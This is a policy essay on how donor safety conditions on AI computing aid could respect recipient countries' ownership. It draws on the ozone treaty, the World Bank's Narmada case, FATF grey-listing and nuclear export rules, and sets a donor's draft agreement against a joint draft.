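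The parties show signs of strain. In July 2026 two countries competed for one seat on the committee that reviews compliance, and the Ozone Secretariat recorded a warning that a vote on the seat would be the treaty's first failure of consensus.

### The Narmada dam and the World Bank's safeguards

The World Bank's safeguards are rules to stop the projects it finances from harming people or the environment. They apply only to those projects, so in practice they bind the countries that borrow from the Bank. The safeguards are approved by the Bank's Board, where richer members have more votes.

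In March 1985 the Board approved support for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada, a river in western India. Bretton Woods Project's *Controversial Sardar Sarovar project dam set to displace thousands* (2017) puts the Bank's total lending at 450 million dollars, which presumably includes the canals. The dam was expected to supply water to about 30 million people in drought-prone Gujarat, but it would also flood land there and in two neighbouring states.

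The World Bank's *Memorandum to Executive Directors on the Sardar Sarovar Dam and Power Project* (1995), by the Bank's own evaluators, gives the best account of what went wrong. The evaluators found that the Bank had broken its own rules. Its guidelines required environmental studies before approval, but the Board approved the project on the understanding that India would submit an environmental plan by December 1985. India missed that deadline and another in 1989, and the plan arrived in August 1993. Bank staff also accepted a resettlement plan that fell short of their guidelines. Their appraisal listed 10,700 families who would have to move, but the true number was about 41,000. The appraisal was too low partly because it left out landless people and adult sons. The Bank's money also didn't pay for the environmental measures.

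After protests in India and abroad, the Bank's president commissioned an independent review in 1991. According to a memo in the World Bank's *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992), its chairman, Bradford Morse, told reporters in June 1992 that the project had gone ahead without the data to assess people's needs or the environmental damage, and without consulting the people affected. The reviewers advised the Bank to step back. The Bank's managers preferred to continue under a new action plan from India, and promised to suspend payments if India did not meet benchmarks by 31 March 1993.

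On 29 March, two days before the deadline, India asked the Bank to cancel the remaining $181.5 million of a $200 million loan.

Indian ministers defended the decision in a parliamentary debate a month later, recorded in the Parliament of India's *Sardar Sarovar Project* (1993). The junior water minister, P. K. Thungon, said India had substantially met the benchmarks but was "disengaging" because people in India and abroad were politicising the project. Nitish Kumar, an opposition member, called this a face-saving device. Another, George Fernandes, suspected the Bank had refused the money first. When members pressed him, Thungon conceded that three conditions were still partly unmet, two of them about finding land for displaced families.

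People still disagree about who ended the loan. *Muddy waters*, a history of the dispute inside the Bank, says the Bank cancelled it, the first time it had ended an agreement over the environment or resettlement. The Indian government later told parliament that the Bank had not withdrawn and that India had stopped drawing the money. The evaluators' memorandum supports India on who formally ended the loan, since India made the request. But the timing suggests that India expected a suspension and preferred to withdraw first.

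Leaving cost India fairly little. The cancelled money was worth roughly 560 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million) at about 31 rupees to the dollar, which was less than 6 per cent of the roughly 10,000 crore that Thungon gave as the project's cost. A planning official told journalists that the national irrigation budget could cover the gap, according to Probe International (1993), though Japan also cancelled a loan for turbines. Meeting the conditions would also have cost little by comparison, as Thungon estimated resettlement at 317 crore. It would have been harder to find the land and let resettlement set the pace of construction.

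India promised to keep meeting the agreed standards without the loan. By 1995 the evaluators saw significant progress on the benchmarks, but important resettlement requirements were still unmet. The Bank's general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, had considered whether India was still legally bound to the Bank. Either way, the Bank had no more of this loan to withhold. India finished the dam, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated it in 2017.

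The dispute had more effect on the Bank than on the dam. In September 1993 the Board created the Inspection Panel, whose three independent members hear complaints from people who say a Bank project has harmed them. The panel investigates whether the Bank followed its own policies and does not judge the borrower. The usual aid conditions give ordinary people in the recipient country no such right to bring a complaint against the lender. Down To Earth's *The World Bank wants to change the way it manages complaints* reports that complaints have come from projects in 56 countries, 26 of them in Africa.

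In 2018 the World Bank began to apply a new Environmental and Social Framework. According to the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, a borrower may propose to use its own laws and procedures if they would achieve results "materially consistent" with the Bank's standards. This is close to what donors had promised on country systems, although the Bank still judges whether the borrower's rules meet that test. For example, a government could run its own form of public consultation if it protected people about as well as the Bank's form would.

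Borrowers had asked for more flexibility and many civil society groups had asked for stricter rules. WRI's *The World Bank Just Overhauled its Safeguards* describes the result as a compromise. EarthRights International's *World Bank's new Environmental and Social Framework is a huge step backward* objected that the Bank had handed much of its duty to check projects to the governments building them. Devex's *No easy path for the World Bank's safeguards* reported that two dozen advocacy groups read a statement and walked out of a meeting with Bank officials during the drafting. Displaced villagers may therefore fear government ownership more than anything else. The rules mainly protect people inside the borrowing country, which is why campaigners there often want them to be stricter than their governments do.

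The Bank's accountability system is now under pressure. The Board is considering whether to merge its three complaint bodies, and lawyers who helped set up the Inspection Panel worry that it could lose its independence in a merger. *At the World Bank, "Efficiency" is Code for "Weak Accountability"*, a TriplePundit opinion piece from September 2026, said that the Board had for the first time overruled the office that handles complaints about private-sector projects.

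### Dirty money and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for combating money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime) and the financing of terrorism or weapons programmes. The G7 governments founded it in 1989. It has about 40 members, most of them rich or large economies, and for years South Africa was the only African one. Yet its standards reach more than 200 jurisdictions through regional bodies in what FATF (2025) calls its Global Network, so most developing countries follow rules they had no vote on.

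FATF has no loans to withhold, so its main sanction is publicity. Evaluators visit a country, check its laws and rate how well they work. If they find serious weaknesses, the government agrees to an action plan and FATF puts the country on its "grey list". It puts the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, on a "blacklist".

A grey listing doesn't oblige banks to apply stricter checks to every customer from the country (National Law Review, *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*, 2026), but many apply more checks anyway because they fear fines at home. In a study published through the IMF, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6 per cent of national output on average after a grey listing. This is a very large effect, though some of it may have other causes, since countries tend to get listed when other things are going wrong too. An earlier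 study of bank messages by Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found a more modest effect, with the number of payments that listed countries received from abroad falling by up to 10 per cent.

With that much at stake, governments pass laws quickly, but the laws may have little effect. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argued in *The Money Laundry* (2011) that developing countries adopted the standard rules because of blacklisting, imitation and competition for investors, and that there was little evidence the rules reduced crime. He also tested the rules by posing as a customer seeking the kind of anonymous company criminals use to hide money.

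In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman repeated the test on a much larger scale, sending thousands of emails to company-formation firms in more than 180 countries. International standards required these firms to identify their customers, but nearly half of those that replied didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in small tax havens, many of which had been under FATF pressure, did better on average than firms in rich countries, and American firms were among the worst. In parts of the United States, no law required the checks, so the standards weren't met even on paper.

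This is awkward for a body led by rich countries. They are formally bound by the same standards, and FATF evaluates them too. FATF (2026) adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February and one on the United States in October, for publication in December. It sometimes grey-lists rich places, including Monaco and Bulgaria. But it has never grey-listed the United States, despite those anonymous companies, and few banks could realistically treat the country as a risky place to do business.

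Compliance is also expensive. To get off the grey list, Monaco changed hundreds of legal provisions and increased its financial intelligence staff from 20 to 80, according to WebTimeMedias' *Monaco sort de la liste grise du GAFI* (2026). A country with too few accountants to audit its own ministries would struggle to do the same. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* quotes FATF's president, Giles Thomson, as saying that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries received the lowest rating for effectiveness. Many of these governments probably can't do what the rules require, though some may be pretending to comply. FATF agreed in October 2026 to give low-capacity countries tailored assessments, so they can start with the reforms that matter most.

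African countries have been leaving the list quickly. Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa left in October 2025, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Concludes Fourth Plenary Under Mexican Presidency* (2025). Algeria and Namibia left in June 2026, according to the US Treasury's *Financial Action Task Force's June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026). Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of Congo followed in October.

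Côte d'Ivoire spent two years on the list. AllAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) credits the country with stronger bank supervision and more investigations and prosecutions for money laundering. Inspectors visited before FATF removed it, which is a better test of the reforms than reading its laws. It is too early to know whether the reforms will last without the pressure of being listed. A government can resent the process and still want to pass, because its banks and exporters benefit when it does.

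### Nuclear help and its conditions

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, comes closest to an explicit exchange of technology for safety commitments. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to get them and agreed to inspections. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Under the same article, all parties agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for it, with consideration for developing areas' needs. All parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

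The inspections work like an audit. Each government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna count and weigh it, install seals and cameras, and check that the figures add up. They aim to notice in time if about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing. An audit of declared sites can't find secret ones, as Iraq showed in 1991. The IAEA then drew up a voluntary additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. If inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's board of 35 governments can report the country to the UN Security Council.

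The five nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept these inspections, though they have volunteered some civilian sites. This inequality is written into the treaty, and developing countries accepted it partly in exchange for the promises in Articles IV and VI.

The IAEA keeps part of the first promise through technical cooperation, which helps countries treat cancer with radiation, breed hardier crops, trace groundwater and control insect pests by releasing sterilised males. Most of this work adds almost nothing to the risk of a bomb. Governments have to pay for inspections through the agency's regular budget, but they fund technical cooperation mainly through voluntary contributions. Developing countries have complained about this for decades, with some reason, since rich countries made funding compulsory for inspections, the part they cared about most.

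Reactors and fuel are riskier, and the dispute over them is about who may buy them. In the 1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor through the Colombo Plan, an aid programme for Asia, and India promised to use it for peaceful purposes. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the explosion peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor and the plutonium. The condition failed because its wording was loose and because Canada had nothing left to withhold that mattered enough.

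The main suppliers responded by meeting in London to agree on common terms of sale. The group they formed, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 member governments and decides by consensus. Since 1992, its members have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the IAEA inspects all its nuclear activities.

Critics call the group a cartel, and as a complaint about who decides, the charge is largely right. A few sellers meet in private and decide who may buy a technology that they also use and profit from, while most buyers are not members. The treaty promised the fullest possible exchange, and the suppliers added conditions that treaty members had never voted on. The word doesn't fit very well in the economic sense, because the group sets neither prices nor sales quotas and its members compete for contracts. The common terms stop a seller from winning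 a contract by asking for weaker inspections. The group has also admitted developing countries that became suppliers, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa.

The group damaged its own case most in 2008, when it exempted India at the request of the United States. India, which had never signed the NPT, offered to put its civilian reactors under inspection but kept its weapons. It still got access to trade that other developing countries had earned by giving up weapons altogether. Those countries could reasonably conclude that having a large market mattered more than following the rules.

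Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In the 1960s, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 could have them within about a decade. Alliances and cost also discouraged governments from building weapons, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But inspections probably made restraint easier by giving each country some assurance that its neighbours were not building weapons.

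The bargain is weakening. In May 2026 the conference that reviews the treaty failed for the third time in a row, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired in February, and negotiators dropped from their draft a direct call for talks on a successor. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the final deadlock on Iran, so anger about technology probably didn't cause the failure. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still listed peaceful uses among the subjects dividing the parties.

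### Acceptance and resentment

| | Ozone treaty and fund | World Bank safeguards | FATF standards | Nuclear rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | All parties | The Bank's Board, where rich members have more votes | About 40 members | Treaty parties; a smaller group of suppliers for exports |
| Are rich countries bound? | Yes, and earlier | Only if they borrow | Yes, but listing hurts the largest ones less | Most are, but five states may keep nuclear weapons |
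| Who pays | Donors pay the agreed extra cost | Mostly the borrower | Each country | Members pay for inspections; aid is voluntary |
| Who judges | A committee of parties, then all parties | The Bank; the Inspection Panel judges the Bank | FATF and regional bodies | IAEA inspectors and board; each supplier for its own sales |
| Cost of a breach | Help first, then possible loss of rights | Suspended payments | Public listing and wary banks | Lost trade, possible UN sanctions |
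| Result | Nearly complete phase-out | Better rules, uneven protection | Many new laws, weak effects in the poorest countries | Few nuclear-armed states, some serious failures |
| Reception in developing countries | Warm, with complaints about money | Governments want flexibility, many campaigners want strictness | Resentment, but strong efforts to get off the list | Support for the aim, resentment of unequal terms |

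Across these cases, recipient countries tended to accept safety rules when they had a real vote, the rules bound rich countries at least as early, donors paid the extra cost, and the first response to a breach was help. They tended to resent rules set by a club that most of the affected countries couldn't join, and penalties that fell harder on the weak. Resentment also grew when rich countries exempted themselves or a friendly country, or treated their own side of a bargain as optional. The ozone treaty has all the features associated with acceptance, while FATF has several of those associated with resentment. The nuclear system is split between a treaty that nearly every country joined and a suppliers' group that most countries can't enter.

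International rules can be effective without being accepted. FATF has changed more laws than the Narmada loan did, without being liked or paying anyone. But where governments only want to get off a list, outsiders have to keep checking that the new laws work.

Four cases can't show that any of these features caused the reception. The features occurred together, so we can't tell from the ozone treaty whether equal voting mattered more than the money. The treaty also dealt with an easier problem, because a few companies made most of the chemicals and substitutes were soon available at a tolerable price. Rich countries may have been willing to share votes because so little was at stake for them, in which case the easy problem would explain both their generosity and the treaty's success. The four cases are also well known, and a search for lesser-known funds with equal voting might turn up several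 that failed.

Each case also differs from AI in ways that affect its lessons. CFCs had substitutes that did the same job without the harm, but a dangerous AI capability may be hard to separate from a useful one. Scientists could measure CFC emissions from the air, while no instrument can detect a dangerous AI capability from a distance. The ozone layer could also withstand a few violations, whereas a single theft of a closed model's weights may be enough to cause the harm that safety rules are meant to prevent.

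The people harmed by a dam mostly live nearby and can see the water coming and complain to the Inspection Panel, but the potential victims of a stolen AI model may live on another continent and not know the model exists. A FATF listing hurts a country financially because every country needs foreign payments and thousands of private banks act on the listing. The few large suppliers of chips and hosted models could play a similar role in AI, though not for open-weight models.

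The nuclear case looks most like AI because the same knowledge can be used in hospitals and in weapons. But nuclear inspections depend on material that is scarce and can be weighed, so stolen plutonium leaves a measurable shortfall. An inventory check would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original file would still be there.

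## How an AI safety condition could respect country ownership

The two governments negotiating an AI project decide what their own agreement says, although the donor can't offer its partner an equal vote in a worldwide treaty, the way the ozone parties did. The governments have to settle what the safety condition covers, why it is there, who writes it, what the donor owes in return, who pays for compliance, who judges it and what follows a breach. On each point, respecting country ownership requires the donor to give up something, usually money, time or leverage.

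### Scope and justification

A recent dispute over health aid shows how a condition can go beyond its purpose. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025 and now negotiates five-year health agreements with individual countries, which KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) tracks. Zimba and Imray (2026), in *Zambia Will Sign $3.6 Billion Health Plan With US*, report that at least nine African governments agreed to send health data and disease specimens within five days of an American request. The stated purpose was to track diseases that could cause a pandemic, which would also protect people in other countries. But the US government could also pass the material to up to ten unnamed American organisations to develop tests and treatments. The country that supplied it would have to pay for any treatment, and American needs would come first.

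Zambia refused these clauses. When it signed an agreement in October 2026, its health minister said it would share only the information needed to monitor and evaluate US-funded programmes, according to Africanews' *Zambia signs health deal with US after removal of data-sharing clauses* (2026). This commitment may be too narrow for the clauses' original purpose, since the agreement no longer obliges Zambia to send specimens from a dangerous outbreak. A better clause might have kept that duty, let the US use the specimens only to track the disease, and guaranteed Zambia access to any treatment developed from them.

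A donor could limit an AI safety condition in the same way. For the minister's request, the agreement would apply the condition to the cluster and any model access with weaker safeguards than ordinary customers get, but not to training courses, crop data or the clinics' ordinary model access. The donor could consult records of large computing jobs to investigate suspected misuse, but couldn't pass them to its own companies. These limits are probably the best answer to the charge of gatekeeping. The donor would give up leverage over the rest of the programme, and perhaps some commercially useful information.

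The agreement should also state the reason for the condition, naming the people abroad who could be harmed and explaining how the donor's assistance adds to the danger. Without this explanation, the donor can't answer the charge of paternalism. The donor may have to admit that its evidence is limited. If some of the evidence would help an attacker, the donor could show it in confidence to a few of the minister's officials and publish a summary. The condition should lapse after a year unless the donor can show that the danger remains, because open-weight models may have caught up by then. Arguing the case again each year would be tedious, but it would keep a temporary precaution from becoming permanent through neglect.

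### Authorship and the donor's own duties

Under the Paris Declaration, the recipient is the natural author of a condition. The ministry would write the first draft, based on the security chapter of its AI strategy, and the donor would propose changes and explain them. This addresses the complaint about exclusion but adds some months of delay. The ministry might also leave out the precaution the donor cares about most.

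Many poor countries have no AI strategy. The Paris Declaration, published by the OECD, addressed a similar problem in fragile states by suggesting "simple planning tools" where a national strategy did not yet exist. For AI, a short security plan for one building could be such a tool. The government could then take its time over a full strategy, and would have less reason to let the donor's consultants write it.

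In return, the donor would accept duties too. It would apply the same controls to similar clusters at home, give six months' notice before ending model access for any reason other than safety, and warn the operator about security flaws it knows of. These promises would address the charge of a double standard, but they could be hard to keep. The donor might have to tighten rules for its own universities, and its intelligence agencies might prefer to keep some flaws secret. Dennis and colleagues warn that even well-intentioned restrictions can concentrate power in a few hands. The donor's duties can't prevent that, but they make the restrictions less one-sided.

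### Paying for compliance

Most of the benefit of a catastrophic-risk condition goes to people outside the recipient country, so there is a strong case for outsiders to pay. The donor could follow the ozone fund's rule and cover the agreed extra cost of meeting the condition.

Suppose the cluster would need basic guarding anyway, at 60,000 dollars a year. The safety condition raises this to 220,000, because the operator must control entry day and night and employ two engineers to keep the records. The donor would pay the 160,000 dollar difference, or 800,000 over five years. If the cluster cost 40 million, that would add 2 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a donor able to afford the chips could usually afford the precautions too.

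Paying for engineers doesn't create more of them, though, and a generous salary may draw the few the ministry has away from the clinics. The Paris Declaration addresses a similar risk in fragile states, where donors promised not to undermine national institutions by "setting high salaries for local staff". So the donor should pay to train new people before the condition takes effect, even if that delays the project by a year. It also has to check the bill, since a ministry that knows someone else is paying may ask for more guards than it needs.

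### Assessment, appeal and penalties

Donors usually judge for themselves whether a country has met their conditions, even though they are a party to any dispute about it. In the Paris Declaration, donors and partner countries promised to assess together whether each side was keeping its aid commitments. They could assess compliance with an AI safety condition the same way, with one inspector from each side and a third from a regional body.

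Inspectors need access to information that the recipient may not want to hand over. Dennis and colleagues write that technical features that let outsiders monitor a computer also limit how freely its owners can use it, which undermines the self-determination that sharing was meant to promote. As a compromise, the operator could keep the records in the country, and inspectors could read them there if they stated a reason. The donor would lose the convenience of monitoring the cluster live from its own capital.

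Since a year without a disaster proves little, inspectors could also run drills in which they secretly start a large unrecorded job and see whether the operator notices. If the operator caught all ten jobs in ten drills, its true detection rate would probably be above 74 per cent, because an operator with a lower rate would catch all ten less than 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). This assumes that the drills resemble real intrusions, which a clever attacker would try to prevent.

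If the two sides disagree about a finding, an appeal panel could decide within a month. Each side would choose the same number of members, and they would choose the chair together. The panel would have to be able to rule against the donor, because an appeal would otherwise be pointless.

Penalties should start small and be limited to the assistance that creates the danger. The donor would first respond to a breach by helping to fix it. If that failed, the donor could withhold further chips, and then end any special model access. It could suspend that access at once if it saw an attack in progress. This is a milder threat than stopping all aid, but a threat to stop everything is hard to carry out. Kenya's Court of Appeal faced a related choice in October 2026, when it lifted orders that had blocked the country's health agreement with the United States over constitutional concerns. As allAfrica's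 *Kenya* (2026) recounts, the judges let the programme proceed during the dispute because patients depended on its treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. An aid official who can punish a missing computer log only by closing clinics will probably also let the aid continue.

### Applying paragraph 16 to the minister's list

The donor made four demands: guards for the cluster, records of large jobs, limits on the model's use, and a law on dangerous AI development. None of them appears in the minister's digital strategy, so each needs a sound justification under paragraph 16 of the Paris Declaration.

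A safety condition can reasonably be said to have a "sound justification" if the assistance adds a serious danger to outsiders, the condition would reduce that danger, and no lighter measure would do nearly as well. Guarding the cluster meets this test. An intruder could use 1,000 chips to run many copies of a capable open-weight model at once, and locks and access controls in one building are about as light as a precaution can be.

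Records would be shared only for large computing jobs. A student's experiment on eight chips adds almost no danger, and requiring records of every job would mostly expose local researchers' work.

The restrictions on use that a donor can justify depend on the model. The provider's terms already cover the version anyone can buy. If the donor arranges a version that refuses fewer requests, the donor can justify a ban on using it to help with attacks, but not a ban on products that compete with the donor's companies.

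The law fails the test because it would apply far beyond the one building where the donor adds danger. If the minister wants such a law for her own reasons, the donor could pay for legal advice and leave the decision to her parliament.

Even when a donor has a good reason for a condition, the Paris Declaration requires it to consult other donors and stakeholders. If three donors are paying for parts of the same project, they should agree on one set of records and one inspection. The Declaration also encourages donors to let one of them lead a task. The Accra Agenda for Action is stricter and requires the donor and the recipient country to agree on the conditions. The donor in this case sent a finished list, so even its demand for guards breaches the procedure until the minister has had a real chance to change it.

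### A financing design from Oxford

One donor and one ministry could adopt most of these choices, but a common fund might make them easier to keep. In *Financing the AI Triad*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to pay for data, algorithms and computing power in poorer countries. They compared nine international funds, including Gavi, which supports vaccination, the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the Green Climate Fund. They chose funds with different purposes, reasoning that a feature common to all of them may also suit AI.

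Under their design, a country team writes an investment case linked to national priorities, with a budget and indicators, and the country endorses it. A "parity board" (the name suggests equal seats for donors and recipients) and a council of independent scientists then review the case's quality, ethics and risk of capture by a company. The first payment normally covers 12 months, during which the country records its starting position. A review at the end of that year can change the activities and indicators, and releases the second payment if performance is good enough. No contributor holds more than 20 per cent of the votes.

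The cap stops a single donor from dictating terms, but where a simple majority decides, three donors with 20 per cent each could together outvote everyone else. The ozone fund's separate majorities protect recipients better. Velasco and colleagues report a similar rule at the Global Environment Facility, where a decision needs the support of 60 per cent of countries and of donors who provide 60 per cent of contributions.

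They also report that, without such protection, indicators selected by Global Fund donors displaced Liberia's own health targets. They blame a concentrated donor base, noting that 50 donors supplied 92 per cent of one funding round. Fifty is a fairly large number, though, so the figure is weak evidence of concentration unless a few of them gave most of the money.

Their evidence that shared control makes funds work better is mixed. The paper's annexes describe "donor dominance" at the Global Fund and an imbalance of power at Gavi, yet these are two of the funds whose results they praise most. They acknowledge that the framework is "not a validated model", that its application to AI is untested, and that no published research shows which kinds of financing build AI capacity in poor countries.

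The paper's safeguards address fraud, corporate influence and ethical problems. The paper mentions that AI can have both civilian and harmful uses but sets no rule on dual use, so a fund that bought large computing clusters would have to add one. The investment case could include the security plan, and the scientists could judge whether the danger to outsiders was real.

Staged funding would suit hardware, which a donor can't easily take back. A fund could deliver 400 of the minister's chips first and the other 600 after the review. The supplier might charge more for two shipments, and a year may be too short to finish a data centre where the power often fails. Officials would also face the usual pressure to release the second payment whatever the review found.

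### Two drafts and one suspected breach

The minister could receive either of the following agreements:

| Part | Donor's draft | Joint draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All the donor's assistance, including health and farm advisers | The cluster, and model access with weaker safeguards |
| Justification | "Safety and security", with no further explanation | A published account of the danger to outsiders, which the donor must renew each year |
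| Author | The donor's lawyers; the ministry has ten days to comment | The ministry, working from its AI strategy; the donor proposes changes |
| Donor's duties | None | The same controls at home, notice before withdrawal, warnings about security flaws |
| Cost of compliance | The recipient pays | The donor pays the agreed extra cost |
| Assessment | The donor's embassy decides | Joint inspectors report; either side can appeal |
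| Breach | All assistance ends | Repairs first, then no further chips, then no special model access |

Ten months after the first chips arrive, the electricity meter shows that 400 of them ran at full load for 60 hours over a long weekend. The job appears in no record. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, they could have performed about

400 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.4 × 216,000 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²² operations.

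That is less than 1 per cent of the estimate for training Kimi K2.5, so nobody trained a frontier model that weekend. But someone could have adapted an existing model or run many copies of one.

Under the donor's draft, all 1,000 chips have already arrived. Embassy staff can treat the missing record as a breach and end all assistance, but most would probably ignore it. If they enforce the agreement, the clinics lose their model and the advisers go home, while the chips keep running in a building that the donor's staff can no longer enter. The minister could have predicted this, so she had a strong reason to withhold the meter reading.

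Under the joint draft, the operator closes the account that ran the job, saves what evidence there is and tells both governments within three days. The inspectors arrive a week later. They may find that a lecturer was adapting a translation model and switched off the records because they slowed it down. If so, the operator makes the records impossible to switch off, and neither government takes further action.

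The inspectors might instead find that criminals had stolen the lecturer's password and used the chips to break into foreign companies. In that case, the inspectors warn the companies, and the donor pays for better login controls. The remaining 600 chips stay in the warehouse until the operator passes a new set of drills. If the ministry refuses to admit the inspectors, the donor can keep those chips and end the special model access. The clinics keep their ordinary model in every case.

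The joint draft has a serious weakness. The criminals had 60 hours, and the measures taken afterward only made the next attack harder. That may be tolerable for a cluster, where the chips' capabilities limit the damage, but it would be useless if someone stole the weights of a closed frontier model, because no later repair could bring them back.

### Regional testing

Joint assessment is of little use if only one side understands the evidence. Rwanda has offered to host shared testing for other African countries, and a centre there could supply the third inspector, run the drills and check the donor's account of the danger. A ministry with two specialists would struggle to cover biology, cyberattacks and local languages, but twelve such ministries could form a shared team of 24, with several people for each subject.

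The centre might conclude that a donor's condition was unnecessary, or find a danger that the donor had missed, perhaps one that arises in a local language. Either finding would give a government firmer grounds for its position than a general suspicion of donors.

Regional support also makes it easier for governments to refuse. When several African governments objected to the American health agreements, Jean Kaseya, the head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control, publicly backed those that wanted to renegotiate, according to Africanews' *Zambia rejects U.S. health aid over mining partnership ties* (2026).

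The centre would need money that a donor couldn't cut after an unwelcome report. Velasco and colleagues recommend funding rounds of three to five years and a reserve that covers 12 months of planned spending. Both would help, though the regional hubs in their paper are for computing, not safety tests. The centre should test closed models on the developer's servers to avoid storing another copy of the weights. It would then depend on developers for access, so donor countries where those developers are based could make securing that access one of their own duties. Other countries in the region may distrust the country that hosts the centre as much as they distrust the donor, so the centre's board would have to represent them too.

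### When a government refuses, and when a supplier may

Suppose the minister wants a closed model's weights stored in her capital, but her government rejects any outside check on their security. The danger is serious, and the developer can decline to supply the weights. Nobody has a right to someone else's model weights, and a refusal leaves her country no worse off than before it asked. The developer should apply the same standard to customers in rich countries and offer her government the safest useful substitute, such as hosted access.

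The donor would be doing something quite different if it cut health aid until she gave in. One test is whether withholding something would reduce the danger even if the government never changed its mind. Withholding the weights would, because there would be no copy there to steal. Cutting off medicines would protect no one from a stolen model, and could work only by hurting patients enough to change their government's mind.

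Donors appear to use unrelated aid this way in practice. A leaked State Department memo proposed showing a willingness to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale" to secure American priorities, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). The press had reported that Washington was linking health money to Zambia's minerals. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (2026) reports that Zambia's health minister denied that any draft of the agreement mentioned minerals, and that the two governments are to negotiate over them separately. Zambia, a large copper producer, got better terms than its neighbours, according to Motsoeneng's *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute* (2026).

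Zimbabwe had less success. It rejected a $367 million agreement partly over the data and specimen clauses, although doctors there warned that refusal could endanger HIV treatment for 1.2 million people. In September 2026 the United States announced that it had ended all health assistance to the country. Washington was already planning to phase out health aid gradually, so the dispute may not explain the whole loss. Ending treatment programmes doesn't help anyone detect an epidemic and may well make detection harder.

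Refusing to supply a model is also harder to defend once people depend on it. A developer that withdraws a hosted model after five years could leave the clinics' patients without a diagnosis, whereas never offering it would have taken nothing from the clinics. Unless someone is misusing the model, the developer owes the clinics notice and time to find a replacement.

Refusing to supply the cluster protects outsiders only if no other supplier will provide it. If a second lender would deliver it without precautions, the first might do more good by supplying it with guards and login controls and dropping the record-keeping requirement. This would reward the minister for bargaining hard, but it would also protect the chips better than a strict condition she could avoid by going to the other lender.

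### When citizens haven't agreed

A government can accept a condition that its citizens would reject. In November 2026, Kenya's High Court ruled that the government had violated the constitution by allowing a US-backed Ebola quarantine facility at a military base without public participation. The 50-bed site had set off deadly protests by residents who feared infection, according to Africanews' *US-backed Ebola quarantine centre violated constitution, Kenyan court rules* (2026). American officials had planned to send exposed US citizens there instead of flying them home.

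Justice Patricia Nyaundi stopped further work and gave the government 45 days to disclose its agreements. The Standard's *US-backed Ebola treatment facility illegal, court declares* reports that officials had withheld the terms, the safety assessments and any parliamentary approvals. Nyaundi accepted that emergencies can be urgent, but ruled that "they do not suspend Constitutional obligations".

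This was a dispute about a building, not an aid condition, but a donor with an AI safety condition could make the same mistake. Urgency is one of the better arguments for such conditions, but it is a poor reason for secrecy. The donor can't decide how another country consults its people without taking over part of their government, but it can publish its own documents and wait for any approval that the recipient's law requires. The United States has a poor record of publishing its health agreements. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) found that the State Department posted five of them in March 2026 and removed them within days, and that two others became public only through leaks.

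Consent should also come early. The Court of Appeal let the health programme continue because patients already relied on it, whereas the High Court could stop an unfinished facility with much less harm to the public. Likewise, a parliament can debate a cluster far more freely before the chips arrive than after hospitals have moved their work onto it. Publication may achieve little in a country without free debate, so the donor there has even more reason to avoid conditions that would help the government watch its citizens, such as a requirement to keep detailed records of who uses the cluster.

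### When the donor breaks the rule, or the rule doesn't work

Suppose the appeal panel finds that the donor lets its own universities run similar clusters with no guards or records. The minister should still keep the recipient's building locked, because the people whom that duty protects did nothing wrong. She could fairly refuse any new conditions until the donor had guards and records at its own sites, and the panel could publish its finding.

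If the donor breaks a promise that protects only the recipient, such as a promise to give notice before withdrawing access, the remedy can be more direct. The donor could deposit a year's running costs with a bank when it signs, and the panel could release the money to the ministry if access ended early. Few donors would want to do this, particularly while their budgets are falling. But a donor that refuses has little reason to object if the minister wants an open-weight model that no one can withdraw.

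A condition can also be fair and still fail. The ministry may have written it, the donor may be paying for it and the engineers may keep perfect records, yet the operator fails to detect seven out of ten drills because nobody reads the records. The two sides should then change the method, perhaps by having software stop any large job that nobody has registered. If that fails too, or if attackers can easily rent the same computing power elsewhere, they should drop the requirement and return the engineers to the clinics.

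Donors may resist, because it is easier for a minister to announce a strict condition at home than to announce its removal. The yearly expiry date helps a little by shifting the burden of proof from the recipient to the donor, who must show that the condition still works.
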